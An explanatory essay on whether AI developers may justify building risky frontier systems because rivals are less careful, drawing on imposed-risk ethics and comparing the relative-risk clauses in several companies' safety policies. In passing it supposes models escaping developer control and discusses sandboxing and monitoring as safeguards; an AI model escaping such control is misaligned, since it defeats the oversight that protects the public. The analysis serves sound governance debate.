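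If the only threat is another developer's version of the same technology, this defence gives a reason to build only while that version exists or is on its way. A ban that removed both versions would protect people better, so the developer must again argue that no such ban is possible.

#### Not building carries a greater risk of its own

Sometimes the danger of doing without a technology comes from nature rather than from a rival or enemy. During Boston's smallpox epidemic of 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people with material from smallpox sores, which usually gave them a milder case and left them immune. About 2% of those he inoculated died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally. Inoculation was dangerous, and its patients could infect others. But for someone likely to catch smallpox, refusing it was more dangerous, so Boylston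 did not need to argue that a careless physician would otherwise have done it.

People make the same kind of case for advanced AI when they say it could prevent pandemics or other catastrophes. This case requires comparing the risk of building with the risk of never building, whereas the relative-safety argument compares developers. Suppose that without the technology there is a 10% chance of some other catastrophe over the next century, and that the technology would eliminate that risk. If the safest developer's system carries a 15% risk, building it makes people less safe than never building, even if a rival's system carries 30%. If the safest developer's risk were 5%, building would be safer than never building, even if there were no rivals.

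Even if going without a technology is dangerous, it might still be too early to build it. Suppose going without it carries a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, or about one percentage point a decade. If ten more years of research would cut the risk from building it from 5% to 3%, waiting would add about one point of risk and remove two. Anyone who argues for building a technology because going without it is dangerous has to compare building it now with building it later, as well as with never building it.

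## How much risk a developer may impose on people who have not agreed to it

A developer can be safer than all its rivals and still exceed an absolute limit on risk. For example, a chemical plant that exceeds a safety limit a hundredfold is still in breach of it, even if the plant next door exceeds it two hundredfold. Regulators in older industries set such limits. Whether AI developers should face one depends partly on when one person may endanger others who have not agreed to it, a question philosophers call the morality of imposed risk.

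### Limits in other industries

The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most that members of the public should bear from an industrial hazard. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. The regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk is between that level and the upper limit, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

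*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same two figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, for British nuclear plants. American rules put the burden of proof on the operator. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Rules can be stricter for accidents that would kill many people at once. Britain's nuclear regulator wants each site's annual chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to stay below 1 in 100,000.

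AI has no equivalent number. Governments and companies have tried to define intolerable risks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most of their thresholds are qualitative or depend on what a model can do. A number would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and how likely several safeguards are to fail together, but nobody understands advanced AI systems well enough to make similar estimates for them.

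### Insiders' estimates

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He is worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

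A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British limit for the public. A developer that halved a 20% risk would reduce it to that 10%. If the risks in the simple example, 30% without the careful developer and 25.5% with it, also covered a decade, they would be about 350 and 290 times the limit.

Hubinger's figure covers the whole field, so it overstates the risk any one company imposes. But a company responsible for only a tenth of that risk would still impose about ten times the limit.

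In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That outcome is vaguer than extinction, and he gave no date, so we can't convert his estimate into an annual risk without guessing.

These are personal judgements, and others reject them. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

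Even the lower figure, 0.38%, is not negligible by industrial standards. Spread over 78 years, it is an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is half the British limit but some 50 times the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. Spread over the same period, the experts' 3% is about four times the limit.

A developer that uses the relative-safety argument can't easily rely on low estimates of the risk, because the argument depends on its rivals being dangerous. If a company just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and is half as dangerous as its rivals, their risk is 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 0.2% over a decade. If it instead thinks its rivals are as dangerous as Hubinger fears, being somewhat more careful isn't enough, because it has to be about 100 times safer than they are to meet the limit.

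### Compton's limit

In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of much of the bomb research. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

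There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck published it 17 years after the conversation with Oppenheimer. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later insisted that the reaction was impossible and that there had never been any such probability. A 1946 technical report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller supports him. It compares how quickly burning air would gain and lose energy, and finds a margin of safety rather than a probability.

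If Compton's account of his attitude is right, though, he applied an absolute limit when the worse actor was Nazi Germany. Hubinger's figure of 10% is more than 30,000 times as high as three in a million.

Compton could not have made an American bomb safer than a German one in this respect, because the danger lay in the physics of the air. If the Germans were going to explode a bomb regardless of what the Americans did, American restraint would have protected people only if the Germans learned of the danger in time. A careful AI developer believes that it can make its system safer than its rivals' systems, which gives it a reason to go ahead that Compton lacked. But Compton's physicists could investigate the danger on paper before anyone built the bomb, whereas AI researchers expect to learn much about the danger of AI systems only from the systems themselves.

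### A right not to be put at risk

People impose small risks on strangers all the time. Lighting a gas stove slightly endangers the neighbours, but hardly anyone thinks it requires their permission. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case in which a woman turns on her stove and accidentally kills her neighbour. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman, 2006) reports that Thomson held that the woman ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove.

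Thomson argued against a general right not to have risks imposed on us. A common objection to such a right is that it seems to forbid almost everything we do. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two answers. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. The second is that the right is not absolute and that people who infringe it owe compensation.

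McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, takes the second approach, using an idea of Thomson's about rights in general. If I need a little of your medicine to save my life while you are on holiday, I may take it, but I still infringe your right to it, which explains why I must compensate you. An infringement is permissible when it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the person whose right it is. For risks, McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive imposes so little risk that the driver's pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. Some risks, such as exposing someone to high levels of radiation, are normally too great for any amount of good to justify without the person's consent.

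McCarthy rejects a threshold because small risks can add up. He imagines Smith getting rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If Smith dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a 1 in a million risk. If only risks as high as the neighbour's infringed a right, Smith would infringe nobody's rights by using the river, although he should expect one death from it, 100,000 times as many as from the pond. McCarthy cautiously concludes that each of the million has a right against Smith and that their rights together weigh more than one person's. A technology that might kill everyone would likewise impose a risk on each of eight billion people.

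How this account applies to a careful developer depends on the baseline. If we compare joining with abstaining, a developer that cuts everyone's risk from 30% to 25.5% burdens almost nobody. But rights don't usually lapse because somebody else is about to violate them, as in the case of the old man whom somebody was bound to rob. On this view, the developer infringes everyone's rights by imposing the 4.5% risk from its own system, but reducing the risk from its rivals by nine percentage points might justify this.

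The second reading is better because it doesn't let two developers both escape responsibility by citing each other. The developer's case can still succeed under it. But McCarthy thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden, so the ratio of two to one is a problem here, as it was for lesser evils, though a smaller one where the people who bear the burden also get the good.

McCarthy adds that someone who could justify imposing a risk without consent should normally still ask for consent, unless asking is unduly onerous. No company can ask eight billion people individually, but it can ask legislatures and accept their answer. The difficulty of asking everyone therefore excuses it only from getting unanimous consent.

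### A fair system of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also starts from a right not to be put at risk, but asks what social arrangement could override it. He first considers the rule that a risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to somebody. This allows a polluter to endanger the people next door for the profit of people far away. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk forbids too much, since other people's driving endangers me and rarely helps me. Hansson's solution is reciprocity. I accept the risk from your driving, you accept the risk from mine, and we are both better off. The exchange can be indirect, as when I live near a factory whose products you use and you live near one whose products I use.

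He thinks reciprocity isn't quite enough, because a society could give one class safe lives and another all the dangerous work, leaving the workers only slightly better off than they would be outside society. So he concludes that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

This test applies to the whole system, so the careful developer can't pass it by comparing itself with its rivals. The developer would have to show that AI development as a whole benefits each person it endangers, and that the benefits are fairly shared. People who never use AI bear the same risk of extinction as a company's shareholders, and they don't get to impose a comparable risk in return. They might still gain a great deal from cheaper medicine or better science, but whether they would get a fair share depends on taxes, prices and laws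 that one developer doesn't control.

A developer could reply that it didn't design the system and is improving it from within. That is a fair answer to the charge that it has made things worse. On Hansson's view, the people at risk would still have a complaint, though perhaps mainly against the governments that allow the race.

Hansson also questions judging risks by expected deaths. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. It doesn't even out over a single event such as a nuclear war or human extinction. A developer that joins a race carrying a 30% risk of extinction and lowers the risk to 25.5% "saves" an expected 360 million of the world's eight billion people, but in the actual outcome either everyone lives or everyone dies. Each person still has a reason to prefer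 the lower risk, so the objection doesn't refute the developer's argument. But we can't treat the 360 million as a secured benefit when weighing it against certain harms.

### Justification to each person

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), proposed that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Under this test, we compare individual people's objections instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. When an act is risky, it isn't obvious which objections to compare. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses two approaches. The ex ante approach is to judge objections by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and the ex post approach is to consider the objections of the people whom the outcome actually harms.

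Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach, which favors the careful developer because most people's prospects improve when it joins in building the technology. The exception is the 90-year-old woman in the earlier example. She would have died before the technology arrived if the developer had not brought it forward from five years away to two. She has about one year of life at stake and loses three months in expectation. A grandchild with 60 years to live gains about 1.7 years in expectation, even though the danger comes sooner for her too. (Both figures leave out any benefits of the technology.) If we compare the two claims directly, the grandchild's is stronger.

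The ex post approach is less favourable to the careful developer. If its system kills everyone, people who would have survived a rival's system have the strongest possible objection. But if the developer abstains and a rival's system kills everyone, people who would have survived the careful developer's system have an equally strong one. People in both groups would lose their lives, so the size of each person's loss can't determine whether the developer should build. Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. The developer would then get credit for lowering the risk, but it would still have to justify itself to the people its system killed.

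On either approach, Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. A developer that justifies building by its own estimate relies on a principle like "anyone who sincerely believes itself the safest may build". That principle would expose people to the risks from every company that believed this, including the mistaken ones. They could reasonably reject it in favour of one that lets a company build only if an independent body agrees that the company's participation lowers the risk. The developer might meet this stricter principle, but its own confidence would not be enough.

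### Taking the wheel from a drunk driver

Defenders of the developer can object that it is reducing a risk people already face, not imposing one. Someone who takes the wheel from a drunk driver on an icy mountain road reduces a danger that the passengers were already in. If she cuts their risk from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10, it would be absurd to tell her to leave the wheel alone because 1 in 10 is still far above any regulator's limit.

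A regulator can close every plant that exceeds a numerical risk limit, so it never has to choose between a bad plant and a worse one. A lone developer may have to make that kind of choice, which is a good objection to treating the limit as a ban on anything that leaves people exposed to more risk than it allows.

But the analogy assumes that taking the wheel stops the drunk from driving. In the simple example, rivals still come first seven times in ten. The careful developer is more like a sober passenger who joins several drunk ones in a fight over the wheel of a moving coach, and the fight itself may cause a crash. If she could have persuaded the others to pull over, joining the fight was a mistake even if she drives better than any of them.

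The analogy also covers only part of what a frontier developer does. A driver who takes over to protect the passengers should slow down and stop where it is safe. If she instead drives on to her own destination at 90 miles an hour, she can't excuse her speed by saying the drunk would have driven at 100.

### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

Another defence is that people would gain enough from the technology to accept the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might enable medicine to cure ageing.

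His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded, he supposes, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

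which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the greatest risk worth taking would be 33%. At a risk of 25.5%, success would have to give people nearly 54 years for them to break even.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries models in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He is more interested in when to build than whether to. Under many assumptions, the best course in his models is to move quickly towards such a system and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers would learn most about its safety once they had it to study.

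A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a chance of dying of about 2.5% a year. If the risk from launching now is 25.5%, an extra year of safety work is worth it if it brings the risk below about 23.6%. A developer that launches without waiting the extra year has to argue that safety research is progressing too slowly to achieve that reduction, or that a rival would use the year to launch something worse.

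If Bostrom is right, a developer wouldn't need dangerous rivals to justify building, because his argument compares building with nobody building. But he considers only people who are already alive, which leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. In an online version of the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that which timeline is best overall also depends on other important factors.

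Critics thought such caveats would get lost. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite it as support for going faster, even though its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Adding up life-years also leaves out much of what living people care about, such as whether their children survive. The reply in that discussion was that a person's interest in a longer life can be one part of a larger moral view and is worth studying separately. Haggstrom was harsher in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58 and thinks the race threatens his chance of reaching 65, and he calls the acceleration he takes Bostrom to favour "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

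The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since surgeons ask their patients first. Bostrom acknowledges that the best timing differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while someone young and comfortable has time to wait. No launch date suits them all, yet whoever launches a superintelligence chooses the date for everyone.

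### What the public says

Polls suggest that most Americans have not consented to the risk. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Gallup, which does not campaign for such limits, found earlier that year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup asked about AI in general, so its poll is weaker evidence about superintelligence.

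The majority in a poll can't consent on behalf of the people who say no. But if everyone had to agree, nobody could build a power station or drive a car. Hansson rejects actual consent as a general test because it would let everybody veto everybody else. Majority approval is a more realistic standard, especially when it comes from a legislature that has heard the evidence and can be voted out. By that standard, the institute's poll counts against frontier developers, because most respondents wanted proof of safety first, and Hubinger says his company doesn't have it.

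These polls asked what the country should do about AI, which is closer to the absolute question than to the relative one. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence might still prefer that a careful company take part if the race can't be stopped. A developer could ask people about that directly and tell them its own estimate of the danger. It would also have to ask people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of those it endangers.

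## Safety policies that measure a developer's risk against its rivals'

Several AI developers have written safety frameworks that let them take their rivals' conduct into account, which turns the relative-safety argument into company policy.

A fixed limit bars a developer from proceeding above a set level of risk, whatever anyone else does. A relative limit lets it proceed if its system adds little to the risk that rivals already create. Suppose a new model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Under a fixed limit of 1%, the developer has to hold it back. Now suppose the rule instead allows any model no riskier than the riskiest one on the market. The developer may then release its model if a rival has already released one with a 3% risk, but not if all the rivals' models are at 1%, although its own model's risk is 2% in both cases.

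### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic began with a fixed but non-numerical limit on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the limit was never fully unconditional.

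Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans nearly match what it recommends for all developers. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever others do. The two differ more for AI that can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks developers at that stage should probably have security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on such security and to monitor its internal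 work more closely, but it does not promise to reach that level of security before it proceeds.

The policy also has rules for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable means assuming that others will build the technology anyway.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high, and partly relies on this argument to go ahead, it has to cover four further matters in its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months:

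- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what good, if any, would come of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds relatively little to the total risk.

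These are good rules for disclosing the argument, but they don't limit its use. The company may argue that its own share of the risk is small, however high the total is. Relying on the argument also doesn't automatically trigger an outside review. Anthropic must get one only if the trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that the public cannot judge its conclusions.

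#### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

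Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It could instead have promised to wait unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. In November it used that freedom to delay its next training run and pause the general release of new advanced models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company with a relative policy can act more cautiously than the policy requires, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so again.

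### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

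OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. It applies only if a rival has already released something, whereas Anthropic can cite what it expects its rivals to do. The third condition also refers to everyone's risk, not only to OpenAI's product. But OpenAI makes the judgement itself and doesn't define "meaningfully".

The last condition is weaker than it seems, because it requires OpenAI to be more protective than the least careful company but not to stay close to the most careful one. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI requires an 8. If a careless rival releases a comparable system with a score of 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the condition.

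Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the new framework appeared. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the document clearly better than its predecessor but still inadequate. It objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That also weakens the promise of public notice, because outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has relaxed requirements that were vague to begin with.

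Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the threshold for critical cyber risk. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring can put that computing power into its products, and this kind of pressure makes a company want an exception. In the rewrite, OpenAI could keep, tighten or remove the 2025 clause.

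A company can relax its own policy without changing what the law requires of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its obligations under European and Californian rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate document for California's SB 53. thezvi sees a danger in separate documents, since a company can write one account of its safety practices for the law and another "for real". But the separation also means that neither company can use a careless rival as an excuse to fall below the legal minimum.

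### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole. According to the framework, these would protect society effectively only if every relevant developer adopted similar ones, and Google's own adoption might depend on whether the others did. This approach resembles Anthropic's later distinction between company plans and industry-wide recommendations. It is looser than OpenAI's clause, which at least names an event that must happen first.

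Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, makes the comparison part of its definition of danger. Meta assigns a model to the critical category if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists, and says it would then stop development until it had reduced the risk. On a natural reading, a model that gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere is not critical. If a rival releases a dangerous model first, Meta could therefore build an equally dangerous one without crossing its own threshold or needing to announce an exception.

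The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses comparison differently. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and may go ahead only if a model meets those criteria. A signatory can skip part of the usual procedure, notably independent outside evaluation, if its new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The signatory has to know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, so it will usually choose one of its own models.

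This use of a relative test is sensible because it saves work when an assessment would largely repeat an earlier one, and it does not let a company accept a risk merely because a competitor has. But companies write the acceptance criteria themselves, so the limit, though fixed, may be too generous.

### The reasons for a relative rule

Anthropic changed its policy mainly on the familiar argument that if one developer pauses alone, less careful companies take the lead. It added that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

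A second reason was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because reaching a higher threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a perverse incentive not to declare that the company had crossed a threshold, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automated AI research. It admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. In practice, a fixed limit gives little protection if the company bound by it also decides, on doubtful evidence, whether the limit has been reached.

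A relative rule doesn't remove that incentive, and it also makes it convenient for Anthropic to conclude that its rivals are dangerous and close behind. Anthropic has less information about its rivals' models than about its own, so this conclusion is harder to check than one about its own models. An outside assessor would have been a more direct remedy.

The argument about a lone pause supports an exception for an emergency in which a careless rival is about to overtake a careful developer, but it doesn't support giving up the general promise before one arises. Anthropic could have kept its fixed limit and added a clause like OpenAI's, setting conditions for suspending the limit. A defender could answer that the old policy's warning already amounted to such a clause, and that it was more honest to stop presenting the promise as firm. The point about honesty is fair, but one critic in an online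 discussion pointed out that if the promise had always depended on what others did, Anthropic could have said so, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a very large change.

Anthropic may also have reasons to keep building AI that do not depend on its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first argument depends on what others would do. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, even a perfect agreement with every competitor would not lead Anthropic to stop, and the lone-pause problem explains only part of its policy.

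### How small additions become a large risk

Marginal reasoning works best for misuse. Suppose a rival has released a model with no safeguards, and 100 criminals use it to plan attacks. If a careful company then removes its own filters, 30 of those criminals might switch to its model, and five people who couldn't use the rival's model might start planning attacks too. The company's model would then be involved in 35 plots, but its marginal risk would come only from the five it added.

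The same reasoning fails when each system adds its own danger. If one model escapes its developer's control, another can still escape too. Suppose five developers each build a system with an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each calls its contribution marginal. The chance that none of the systems causes a catastrophe is 0.99^5, or about 95.1%, so the total risk is about 4.9%.

Each developer can accurately say that its own decision adds little risk. If the other four are going ahead, the total risk without it is 3.9%, so it adds only about one percentage point. A rule that allowed any developer to add up to one point would approve all five, and with 20 developers it would approve a total risk of 18%. These totals would be lower if the systems tended to fail for the same reasons. If all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total would be 1%. Developers that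 want to rely on this overlap should have to show that it exists.

A rival's carelessness may be a reason to relax some safeguards but not others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes containing models during research, monitoring their behaviour inside the company, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. A rival's careless release mainly affects the case for safeguards against misuse. It gives OpenAI no reason to weaken its sandbox, because a model that escaped would add a new danger whatever the rival had done.

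A relative limit can also rise over time. Suppose the first model on the market carries a 1% risk, and each new release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last. The second model may then carry a 1.1% risk, and the third 1.21%. After five such increases the limit is about 1.6%, although no developer exceeded the previous model's risk by more than 10%.

| Rounds after the first model | Risk the rule allows |
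|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 10.8% |

If each round lasted seven weeks, about as long as the median leading model has recently stayed in the lead, 25 rounds would take less than three and a half years. These risks are for one model at a time. If several developers released models at each new limit, the total risk would rise faster, because their risks would add up as in the first example.

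None of the companies has adopted a 10% rule. But phrases like "does not meaningfully increase" can have a similar effect if each company applies them to the latest release and ignores the earlier ones.

### Rules that keep the total down

A fixed ceiling stops the increase over time. If no model may carry more than a 1.2% risk, the developer in the second example can take the first step to 1.1% but not the next one to 1.21%. A fixed baseline also works, because if each release may be at most 10% riskier than the first model, rather than the latest one, the limit stays at 1.1%. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It compares what a team could do with Claude to what the team could do with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make the same help from Claude look less dangerous.

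A ceiling on each model does not limit the number of models, so the first example requires adding up the risk from all of them. Under a 3% ceiling for the whole industry, three developers with independent 1% risks could go ahead, because their combined risk is just under 3%. A fourth would raise it to 3.9%. A regulator or a binding agreement would have to determine which three may build, because each developer, deciding alone, could claim a place.

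Public notice gives legislators, customers and other developers a chance to object, although it doesn't limit the risk directly. It is most useful before the decision. OpenAI's clause includes public acknowledgement among the steps the company would take when adjusting its requirements. Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for a model it uses only internally, the analysis may appear up to 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Notice can also do harm. If one company announces that it has relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite the announcement as evidence that the market has changed and use it to justify relaxing its own.

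Outside confirmation partly addresses that problem, because the company must prove its claim about the rival before acting on it. The checker needs access to both companies, which an evaluator embedded in only one of them lacks. thezvi doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, which is another reason to let an outsider reject the report, not just comment on it.

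| Safeguard against rising risk | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on risk | None | None |
| Count of total risk | OpenAI must judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Anthropic must discuss industry-wide risk, but sets no limit on it |
| Public notice | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | Anthropic must publish its reasoning, sometimes after the decision |
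| Outside confirmation | Not among the four conditions | Only in some cases |

A company that adopted a strict ceiling alone would still face the problem Anthropic describes, since its rivals could ignore the ceiling. A ceiling that bound all of them would remove that reason for an exception. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. If those standards only require each developer to be about as careful as the others, they will have the same flaw as the relative clauses, because the whole industry could become more dangerous and still meet them.

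## What a developer owes if it builds on these grounds, and when it must stop

A developer has met every objection so far if others will build the technology, the developer is safer than they are, its joining them lowers everyone's risk, and no law or agreement could stop them all. It may then build, but its permission depends on what others are doing, which can change while it works. It also takes on duties that the maker of a harmless product does not have.

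### Wisor's problem of worse actors

The philosopher Scott Wisor set out some of those duties in "The Moral Problem of Worse Actors" (2014). An agent faces this problem when it has serious moral reasons not to do something, but someone else will do it if the agent refuses, with much worse consequences. In one of Wisor's examples, an oil company's payments help fund a genocidal regime, but if the company leaves, one with worse environmental and labour practices may buy its assets. In another, an engineer could help develop weapons of mass destruction, and if the engineer refuses, the job would go to someone more ambitious and less scrupulous.

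Something like the oil example happened in Sudan. In 2003 Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, gave in to years of protest over the government's war in the south and sold its share in the country's main oil project to an Indian state company. The project kept producing oil, and the new owner had less to fear from Western campaigners.

Wisor thinks a worse actor can sometimes make an otherwise wrong act permissible, or even obligatory. He goes further than Lazar and Graham, who think lesser evils are often optional. But he thinks the act stays objectionable even when the agent ought to do it. Philosophers say an agent has dirty hands when it does something people normally ought not to do because refusing would have much worse results. Wisor thinks such an agent still has something to answer for, and therefore owes more than one that did nothing objectionable. A utilitarian would disagree if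 the agent had chosen the best available outcome.

Refusing can also bring responsibilities, though different ones. For example, the engineer who turns down the weapons job might have a duty to try to warn people about the programme.

### What the agent then owes

Wisor uses the term "expressive responsibility" for the duty to speak openly about the act. He draws on Robert Goodin's advice that people who break a social norm for a good reason should admit it, promise to follow the norm in other circumstances, urge everyone else to follow it, and insist that nobody treat their conduct as a precedent. A frontier developer could say, "Nobody should be building this so fast. We are doing it because others are, and we would stop if they did." Without such a statement, people who see a respected company building the technology may conclude that nothing is wrong with building it.

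Under regulatory responsibility, the agent should restrain its own conduct and work for rules that would bind the worse actors too. Wisor discusses a model in which a group of countries adopts a policy and then pressures those that refuse. Joseph Stiglitz made a similar proposal for the climate, under which countries that missed their emissions targets would face sanctions in proportion to the shortfall. Such rules reduce replacement by penalizing the worse actors.

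Wisor is inclined to extend this duty to any company that takes part in the wider system and benefits from it, even an oil company that has never worked in a war zone. By the same reasoning, the chipmakers, cloud companies and investors who profit from AI should also support rules for it.

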